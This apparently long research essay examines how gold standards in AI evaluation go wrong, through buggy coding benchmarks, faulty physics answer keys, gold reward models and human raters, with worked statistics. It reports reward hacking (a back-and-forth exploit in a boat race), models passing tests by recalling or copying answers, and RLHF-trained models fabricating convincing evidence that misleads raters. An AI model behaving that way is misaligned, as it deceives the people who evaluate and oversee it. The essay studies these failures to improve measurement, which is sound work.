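In the boat race, the hidden score distinguishes sailing laps from exploiting the visible reward. The agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise and loses 1 per step. Stepping back and forth over a single arrow therefore gains 1 point every two steps, or 25 over a 50-step run. Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed proper laps and earned 24.07. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on the visible reward learned the back-and-forth trick and earned about 22. The visible reward barely separates these policies, but the hidden score,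 which is the number of clockwise steps minus the number of anticlockwise ones, was 48.42 for the laps and close to zero for the trick.

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether a low hidden score might mean only that the model didn't know its objective. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its objective was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. This was still well below the 48.42 that the Thinking model scored without a stated goal. They conclude that unclear instructions are not the main explanation for the low scores.

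That conclusion seems too strong. Stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models, 31 of 57 points. They also describe the Instruct model's original behaviour as a clear exploit, yet its visible reward was −19.94, about 45 points less than the back-and-forth trick would have earned. It did badly on both scores, which looks more like confusion than reward hacking. The experiment also covers only the boat race, so we can't tell from it how a model would have treated the off switch if someone had explained it.

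### Hidden tests as the truth about code

For programming tasks, T is usually a set of tests that the model can't see. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark, has 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix. Its change counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the original human fix and breaks none of the older ones. Programmers wrote the tests that came with the fix to check that one fix, and a different fix can be just as good.

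OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a second team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests depended on details of the implementation that a correct fix need not share. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. A correct fix that uses any other name fails.
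- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra functionality. One bug report describes a single problem with a function for modular roots, but the original fix dealt with three, and the tests check all of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

The engineers looked only at problems that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% rate applies to those problems and not to the whole benchmark. Even if all the others are sound, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty.

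The audit also found solutions that passed for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't clearly specified in the bug report. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1 and guessed that hidden tests would check for it. Its change worked, but partly because it remembered the answer. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts word for word.

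These two faults make each other worse. A test that requires an unstated name fails a model that solves the problem from scratch and passes one that has seen the solution. On such a problem, T ranks the two models in the wrong order if G is the ability to fix unfamiliar bugs.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Again, many tests are so strict that they fail correct work, but this audit also found tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects'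 commit histories, the records of past changes.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

Even a sound test suite checks only what the code does. The maintainers who decide which changes to merge into a project also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

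That figure is already adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had all merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted counts as 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the test score.

The maintainers gave different kinds of reasons. Some changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so the tests passed work they should have failed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's style. The tests correctly passed these changes if G is a working fix, but if G is a change that someone will accept and maintain, T left out part of the job. METR also points out that the models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after feedback, and that the newest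 model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR and OpenAI got different but compatible results on how often the tests reject correct work. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one bug. OpenAI selected 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found faults in well over half. It checked whether the tests could reject a correct fix, while METR checked whether they had rejected one in its sample. A test can be much too strict and still reject no correct fixes until a model writes one of an unexpected kind.

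In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to put the maintainer's judgement into T. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks and a grading rubric for each. Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails one scores zero because the maintainer would refuse to merge it. Programs check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. If an ordinary test would fail a correct solution because of a function's name, a language model first adapts the test to the solution.

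One of the tasks shows how hard it is to say when a standard rejects correct work. The task was to write a function that prints warnings and use it wherever the program prints one. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the same error output. Users see the same text either way, but the rubric treats this as a blocker because a later edit to the function might not affect the other lines. The rubric therefore rejects a solution that is correct for someone who only wants the right text on the screen but defective for the maintainer who will have to edit the function.

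### Answer keys in physics

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found many wrong verdicts even on physics problems with a definite final answer, which seem to leave less room for argument because grading them doesn't depend on a maintainer's taste. They had noticed that models scored badly on physics benchmarks while physicists reported good results from using the models. They recruited faculty members and graduate researchers to audit six benchmarks and matched each problem to someone who worked in its subfield. The auditors sorted apparent failures into model errors, grader errors, and faults in the question or answer key.

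In the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and examinations, the auditors examined 152 apparent failures and attributed four to the model. Many of the others were grader errors. One problem was to find the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top of them, each ball weighing $P$. GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, and the answer key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The two expressions are equal, but the program that compared them gave the model zero.

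Faults in the questions and keys take more expertise to find. A question may leave out an assumption that changes the answer, such as a boundary condition, or the key may be wrong. In one benchmark of condensed matter theory, the auditors kept 49 of the 50 questions but had to repair 29 of them. For another benchmark, CritPt, they had no access to the official solutions and derived their own. The new key is probably better, given how the old scores compared with physicists' experience, but it is a second T written by people, and the auditors could not compare it with the first.

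Artificial Analysis had reported an average of 32% for GPT-5.6-Sol on CritPt's 70 problems. The model averaged 87.5% on the 54 problems the auditors kept, with their repairs and answer key. It did nearly as well on those problems before any repairs, so Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the answer key and grader. When an agent is at least as good as the person who wrote the key, a mismatch with the key is not strong evidence that the agent is wrong.

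### What it took to find the faults

Defenders of written standards can reasonably reply that people found these faults and repaired many of them. Ansari and colleagues published corrected questions and answers. OpenAI stopped using both coding benchmarks once it knew about their problems. Nobody could have corrected a vague impression of quality this way, because it has no particular line to fix.

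But finding the faults took far more work than running the benchmarks. To build SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, about 5,100 reviews in all. They were trying to remove the same kinds of fault that OpenAI found a year and a half later, in a second audit that took at least 828 more reviews. For SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours in all. Even with a large team, Ansari and colleagues could audit only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems because they ran short of people and expertise.

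AI models are reducing the human work needed for these audits. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI's agents inspected the code, ran the tests and studied failed attempts before a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, compared with 249 for the human engineers. It fell furthest behind the engineers in noticing when T would pass bad work. The engineers chose tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent process.

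Fixing a fault also requires reporting it to someone who will act on it. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the entire benchmark by one person, who judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor reported this to the benchmark's repository and got no reply.

The bigger difficulty is that people have much more reason to look for standards that reject correct work than for standards that pass bad work. Developers want to know why a capable model scored badly, but a score that is too high gives them little reason to investigate. OpenAI began its first audit after progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the physics audit began with scores that looked too low. Both audits mainly examined problems that models had failed, so they had little chance of finding a test that was too lenient or a wrong answer that happened to match a wrong key.

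Someone has to examine successes to find those faults. Lu and colleagues do this before release. Each task's author acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writes an unusual but valid one to see whether it fails. Çağatan and Zhao did it afterwards, by reading the transcripts behind a score of 41.27, which was already close to the maximum.

They could do that because a language model writes out its reasoning, which not every agent does. In the original gridworld experiments, one of the two algorithms, Rainbow, also left the shutdown button alone but produced no transcript. Leike and colleagues could explain its behaviour only because earlier theory had predicted that algorithms of its type would be indifferent to interruptions. Even then, the result depended on a small change they had made to how Rainbow learns from an interrupted move.

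## Reward models and human raters as the gold standard

For many tasks, such as writing a faithful summary or giving useful advice, nobody can write a program to check the result the way a test checks whether a bug is gone. For such tasks, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm optimises the language model for the reward model's score. The reward model is P, and T can be either the people themselves or a second model that stands in for them.

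### The gold-model experiment

The experiment in which Gao and colleagues stipulated that a model's scores were the truth ran as follows:

1. As the gold reward model, T, they took a model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons.
2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scored both, and the experimenters marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They collected 100,000 such comparisons and held back 10% for testing.
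3. They trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so all were smaller than the gold model.
4. They optimised a policy for one proxy's score, without using the gold model.
5. They scored the policy's answers with both models at many points along the way.

Optimisation used either best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, or reinforcement learning. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score typically rose to a peak and then fell.

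To describe the curve, they measured how far the optimised policy $\pi$ had moved from the initial policy. Their measure was the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. It is zero if nothing has changed and large if the new policy often writes answers that the old one would hardly ever have written. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for a thousand answers. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the formulas that fitted best were

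$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gold model's average score, measured in standard deviations from the initial policy's score. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly the gains reverse. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the distance at which the gold score peaks:

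$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold model's score under best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers per prompt, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. Generating more answers than that lowers the chosen answer's gold score.

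Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is wrong near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further from its starting point before the gold score began to fall. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing.

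Well-behaved random noise in the proxy would not explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, optimisation would partly select for answers whose noise happened to be high. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never go down. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates a case of this kind. Picking the best of 4,096 candidates with a scorer that has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth gives 50.2% of the gain from a perfect scorer.

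Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

### Why use a model instead of people

The obvious reason to use a reward model instead of human raters as the gold standard is that people take far longer to score answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and sampled up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. Writing and scoring those 12.5 million answers took about 700 hours on one type of graphics processor. At a minute per answer, a person would need about 208,000 hours to score them, or roughly a century of full-time work. An experimenter could ask people to score only the winning answers, but the resulting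 curve would be much noisier.

A gold model also scores a given answer the same way every time, so another group can rerun the experiment and expect the same scores. Human raters are less consistent. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%.

With a gold model, the experimenter also knows exactly how the labels were produced and can change one thing at a time. Coste and colleagues ran an experiment once with the gold model's labels intact and once with 25% of them wrong, to imitate human disagreement. Averaging five proxies' scores avoided the downturn in best-of-n sampling with clean labels but not with noisy ones. They couldn't have made this comparison with human labels, because there is no way to remove the noise from those.

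Pairing a large gold model with small proxies imitates the gap between human judgement and reward models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats human judgement as a function that no reward model can represent exactly, and a small model similarly lacks the capacity to copy a large one perfectly.

This seems a reasonable way to study imperfect copying. But the gold model is the same general kind of neural network as the models trained to copy it, which probably makes it easier to copy than a person. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random doesn't make the setup much more like human rating either, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. If most raters are misled by a confident tone, their errors don't cancel out, and the reward model learns them as if they were preferences.

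### How a proxy and its gold standard come to share a mistake

In the gold-model experiment, the proxy learns what a good answer is only from the gold model's labels, which include the gold model's mistakes. If the gold model gives long answers too much credit, its labels favour length, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy learns to pad its answers. Both scores go up, so the experimenter's graph shows an improvement even though a human reader would notice the padding.

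Reward models can favour longer text more than people do. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had people make small edits that improved summaries, then checked how often a reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with the same kind of setup, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

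The gold-model design measures the gap between the proxy (P) and the gold model (T). Comparing the two cannot reveal an error they share, so the gold score can keep rising after people would have started to prefer the original policy. The peak of the gold curve is therefore not a safe estimate of how much optimisation people would tolerate.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their own work is that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball, because the labellers chose what looked right to them. A reward model trained on those labels would have learned to reward the appearance of grasping. If an experimenter had then declared it the gold model, the trick would have counted as correct by definition.

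They also worry that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, so results from the synthetic setup might not carry over to people. All their reward models started from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, and models with a common origin may mis-score the same answers even when the errors don't come from the labels. Coste and colleagues reduced this risk by using proxies from a different model family, Pythia, but those proxies were still trained on the gold model's labels.

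Some standard remedies don't correct errors that proxies inherit from the gold model. Coste and colleagues had most success when they trained five proxies and either penalised answers on which the proxies disagreed or used the lowest of the five scores. This works against mistakes that only some of the proxies make. If the gold model overrates long answers, all five proxies learn to overrate them too, so their scores agree.

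Collecting fresh labels as the policy changes has the same weakness. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting the optimisation into $k$ rounds with a new proxy for each would raise the final gold score by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. The new labels correct the proxy where it differs from the gold model, but they don't fix the gold model's own differences from people's judgments.

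The problem also occurs outside experiments. Many developers now use a language model instead of human annotators to compare answers. Wang and colleagues point out that the reward then inherits that model's blind spots, and that repeatedly training the policy and its evaluator can leave both with the same blind spots.

Attempts to leave the synthetic setting can recreate it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all studies of over-optimization are synthetic, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to keep up with a training run. For a more realistic test, it uses GPT-4o in place of human raters. Its proxy was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences came from GPT-4, so P and T derive from closely related models.

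### A gold model that a policy could hack

A gold model is itself a trained reward model, so optimising against it directly can go wrong too. Laidlaw and colleagues used a gold model with 8 billion parameters and a proxy with 70 million, and they report only that the gold model "could be hacked with enough optimization pressure."

We don't know how much optimization pressure it took or what the hacked answers looked like. But the remark implies that they had some standard other than T. A policy that hacks the gold model gets a high gold score, so they must have judged its answers some other way, presumably by reading them.

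This doesn't invalidate their main experiment, which optimised policies against the proxy and used the gold model only for evaluation. The proxy was trained on an existing preference dataset, not the gold model's labels, so it had less opportunity to pick up the gold model's mistakes. Training on the proxy without any penalty for leaving the base policy cut the median gold score from 16.37 to 9.16, so the gold model was good enough to detect that failure.

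It looks less reliable on smaller differences. Laidlaw and colleagues compared their $\chi^2$ penalty with the usual KL penalty, using the best strength and five training runs for each. They also used GPT-4o-mini as a second judge to compare each trained policy's answers with the base policy's. The win rate is the percentage of these comparisons that the trained policy won.

| Penalty | Median gold score | Standard deviation | Median win rate | Range of win rates |
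|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\chi^2$ | 16.94 | 0.07 | 52.83 | 51.98 to 53.98 |
| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 | 51.50 | 11.93 to 53.75 |

The $\chi^2$ penalty scored slightly higher with both judges, but the medians are close. Both win rates are only just above 50%, so neither method improved much on the base policy as measured by the second judge. The main difference is that one KL run won only 11.93% of its comparisons, which Laidlaw and colleagues describe as reward hacking.

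The five gold scores have a median of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so none can be below about 16.1. The run that lost 88% of its comparisons with the base policy therefore scored at most about 0.3 points below that policy on the gold model, whereas the unpenalised policy scored about 7 points below it. The gold model seems to have hardly penalised a failure that the second judge readily detected.

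The answers could also have lost most comparisons because each was slightly worse, or because GPT-4o-mini penalized something harmless. Someone would have to read the answers to find out. But if the experimenters had relied on the gold model alone, they might have thought this run was only mildly disappointing.

### People as the gold standard

Two years before the gold-model experiment, Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human preferences as T. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model that had learned from human comparisons. They optimised a series of policies increasingly hard against an early version of that reward model, then asked labellers to compare the results with summaries the posters had written themselves. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores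 were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

This is good evidence that the rise and fall is not an artefact of using a model as the judge. However, it is a single curve for one early reward model, which is too little data to fit a formula to. Labelling the training data for the whole project took thousands of hours.

Using people as T also leaves open whose judgement counts. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they themselves judged good, and hired labellers because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. So Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the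 time.

These figures show that the labellers had learned the researchers' standard, but not whether that standard was good. Training labellers to agree with researchers also passes on any mistakes the researchers make. This probably matters little for summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues say that where people disagree about what a model should do, researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard, and that the people affected should help define good behaviour.

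### Approval without correctness

Raters can also be wrong about plain facts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* on tasks with known answers, so they could check the raters as well as the model. They distinguish three rewards: the one used in training (P), the human raters' verdict, and correctness, which they treat as what developers really want.

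In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people had established the correct answers with no time limit. The researchers trained the model on two reward models, one that imitated human verdicts on this kind of argument and a general one based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

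The other task was programming, where a program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average. A pilot study had found that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers set P to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests. P correlated more strongly with raters' verdicts (0.59) than correctness did (0.49).

Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Across the three setups, RLHF barely changed how often the model was correct, but it changed the raters' verdicts a great deal:

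| Task and training reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

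If Wen and colleagues had used approval as T, they would have seen P and T rise together and reported that training worked. In the first row, the raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which makes them a less accurate gold standard than random guessing.

The raters weren't careless with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests than they did for the original model's. But the trained model's incorrect programs tended to be harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that raters wrote. One passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. On the questions, the trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence.

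Here, P and the raters share an error because they lack the same information. Most people need about 15 minutes to read 4,000 words, so raters with three minutes had to rely heavily on the argument. In programming, both P and the raters relied on a few simple tests. Wen and colleagues also trained control models on correctness itself. These models became more accurate, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

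### What a re-examination found

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions no longer had an answer in the text the model received. The reward models received only the question, the two choices and the argument, without the passage.

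Under those conditions, the policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not reward it for doing so. When Chandna and colleagues reran the code with the general reward model, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then fixed that setup by giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer language model that could take in longer texts, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the proxy score rose too. When they withheld the missing text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall.

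Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was intentional, because real raters can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper doesn't mention this, and that a developer would regard the limited information as a serious bug.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, at least for the question-answering task. It weakens the finding about raters less. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and the raters in that study approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained, whatever caused the model to write them. This finding matters more for choosing a gold standard, because a bug can make a model more persuasive, as normal training can.

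The programming result has also held up better, but nobody has rerun the task with its faults repaired. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short in training, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. The training reward was also deliberately narrow, so the result shows what can happen when P copies the raters' shortcuts, but not how often a typical reward model does so.

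### Whether the curve reappears

Some recent experiments that check a trained evaluator against verifiable answers find that its score diverges from accuracy, but accuracy doesn't always rise and then fall. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes several of these experiments. The closest match to the gold-model curve is a 2025 experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, in which a model earned reward for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agreed on. After long training, reward could diverge from accuracy, and the model produced template answers or collapsed.

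In a 2026 experiment by Zhou, the policy trained against a judge that had no reference answer. The policy's wrong answers became more convincing, but its accuracy did not improve, much as in Wen and colleagues' results. In the repaired question-answering experiment, reward and accuracy rose together throughout. These differences probably depend largely on how well the evaluator can judge correctness. Training length also matters, and accuracy might still have fallen in a longer run of the repaired experiment.

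*Proof-Carrying Cognition* draws the much stronger conclusion that human raters, reward models and model judges all fail under enough optimisation, and that reliable checkers exist only for formal domains such as mathematical proof and running code. It cites the gold-model experiment as direct evidence, but that experiment tested only small reward models that had learned from a larger one. For human raters and large gold models, the evidence is a few experiments and a one-sentence remark. The claim may well be true, since nobody has presented an evaluator of open-ended answers that stays reliable under unlimited optimisation. Running code is also a weaker exception than it sounds, because its tests are often faulty.

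The survey also reports that in Zhou's experiment, wrong answers that had become convincing to the judge used in training could convince judges from other model families. An experimenter who adds a second judge, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, can therefore learn a lot when the two judges disagree, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are good.

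## How results change when the gold standard is wrong

A mistake in T can invalidate one conclusion from an experiment without affecting another. For example, training on mean velocity lengthens commutes regardless of what road users want, but whether one mitigation works better than another may depend on a term that nobody thought to include in T. For each kind of conclusion, we can work out which parts of T have to be right and how much the conclusion changes when they are wrong.

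### That training on P lowers T

The least demanding conclusion is the existence claim that training on P lowers T for this pair of rewards. To show this, the experimenter has to compute both rewards correctly and average enough runs to rule out luck. Like the definition of a hackable pair, the claim doesn't involve G.

Calling the result harmful is a further step. With the invented numbers for the ramp, the 21 cars spend 1,890 seconds on the road in total if the ramp car merges and 2,700 if it parks, so parking costs 810 seconds. Now suppose that each merge carries a one in 10,000 chance of a crash, which T ignores and parking avoids. Parking is then better overall if a crash costs more than 8.1 million seconds, or 2,250 hours, which is a little over a year of full-time work. A crash that badly injures someone could easily cost that much. T would still have fallen, but "harmful" would be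 the wrong word. (Anyone who accepts this argument should also close the ramp to human drivers, so they would probably want to check the crash figure first.)

The same distinction affects the main count in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. T fell in five pairs, three from the traffic simulator, one from the epidemic and one from the glucose task. Some readers will reject the political cost in the epidemic reward and see the glucose result as a conflict between two legitimate interests. They will count only three cases of harm, all from traffic, and three of the four phase transitions. Training on one reward still lowered the other in all five pairs.

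The four pairs in which T did not fall are weaker evidence, because the agents could have damaged something that P and T both leave out.

### The size of the shortfall

Testbeds also measure how much of an improvement in P is real. We can extend the simple case that Gao and colleagues work out, in which P is the gold score plus independent noise, by adding an error that P shares with the gold standard:

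$$P = G + s + e, \qquad T = G + s + u$$

Here $s$ is an error shared by P and T, such as scoring long answers too highly. P's own error is $e$, and T's is $u$. Suppose $G$, $s$, $e$ and $u$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, with invented variances of 1 for $G$, 0.5 for $s$ and 0.5 for $e$.

For quantities like these, the average value of $X$ among answers with proxy score $p$ is

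$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid P = p] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, P)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)}\,p$$

Only the terms that $X$ and $P$ have in common contribute to the covariance, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(P) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(T,P) = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(G,P) = 1$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid P=p] = 0.75\,p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[G \mid P=p] = 0.5\,p$$

For each one-unit increase in P, T rises by 0.75 and G by 0.5. The testbed therefore shows a shortfall of 0.25, the gap between P and T, when the real shortfall is 0.5, the gap between P and G. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest P, that answer scores about 3.5 above average on P, 2.7 on T and 1.8 on G.

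In general, the testbed sees this share of the real shortfall:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If P's errors are all shared, the testbed shows no shortfall. More testbed data would not help, because $G$ and $s$ appear only as a sum. The P and T scores would be exactly the same if $G$ had a variance of 1.5 and there were no shared error.

An independent error in T does much less damage. If P is unchanged but $T = G + u$, where $u$ has a variance of 0.5, the covariance of T with P is 1, so T rises by 0.5 for each unit of P, just as G does. The experimenter gets the right shortfall on average, but needs twice as many answers for the same precision, because the variance of T at a given P is 1.0, compared with 0.5 for a perfect gold standard.

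This T and $T = G + s$ have the same correlation with G, about 0.82, but one gives the right answer and the other hides half the problem. So an experimenter who reports only how well T agrees with people leaves out the more important fact, which is whether P has the same errors as T.

T's error can also be the opposite of P's. Suppose P overrates unfamiliar solutions and T underrates them, so that $T = G - s + u$. The covariance falls to 0.5 and T rises by only 0.25 per unit of P, so the testbed shows a shortfall of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

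In this model G never falls, because the relationships are linear. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, gold scores rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues connect ordinary noise with the initial slope, $\alpha$, which a shared error can inflate. Suppose the gold score follows an invented best-of-n curve, $d(1 - 0.2d)$, where $d$ is the distance from the initial policy, and 0.3 of the initial slope comes from padding that the gold model wrongly rewards. The curve for G is then $d(0.7 - 0.2d)$.

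| | Gold score highest | G highest |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Answers per prompt | about 1,400 | about 57 |
| Gain in gold score | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| Gain in G | 0.50 | 0.61 |

A developer who stops where the gold score peaks still improves on the initial policy, but by less than half as much as the gold score indicates. They would have done better with about one twenty-fifth as many answers.

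### Hacking rates

When T gives a yes-or-no verdict, even random errors cause bias. The only possible error on a clean run is to flag it as a hack, so if nearly all runs are clean, false alarms can outnumber missed hacks. Random errors in a score can cancel out, because some are too high and others too low.

Let $p$ be the true share of runs that are hacks. Sensitivity is the probability that T flags a hack, and specificity is the probability that it passes a clean run. T flags a share $p \times \text{sensitivity}$ of all runs correctly and a share $(1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$ wrongly, so

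$$\text{observed rate} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

With an invented sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.95, this gives:

| True hacking rate | Hacks that T flags | Clean runs that T flags | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80% | 4.95% | 5.75% |
| 5% | 4.00% | 4.75% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 16.00% | 4.00% | 20.00% |
| 60% | 48.00% | 2.00% | 50.00% |

A mitigation that cut the true hacking rate from 5% to 1% would remove four fifths of the hacks, but the rate measured with T would fall by only about a third. At a true rate of 1%, about 86% of the runs flagged by T are false alarms. T overstates hacking rates below 20% and understates rates above it.

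Solving the formula for $p$ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For an observed 5.75%, this is $0.0075/0.75$, which recovers the true 1%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the correction to language models that judge other models' answers. Both estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a smaller set of answers that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and it reduced the bias for all six models they compared. But none of the seven judges they assessed on this benchmark was accurate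 enough for its corrected score to be more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

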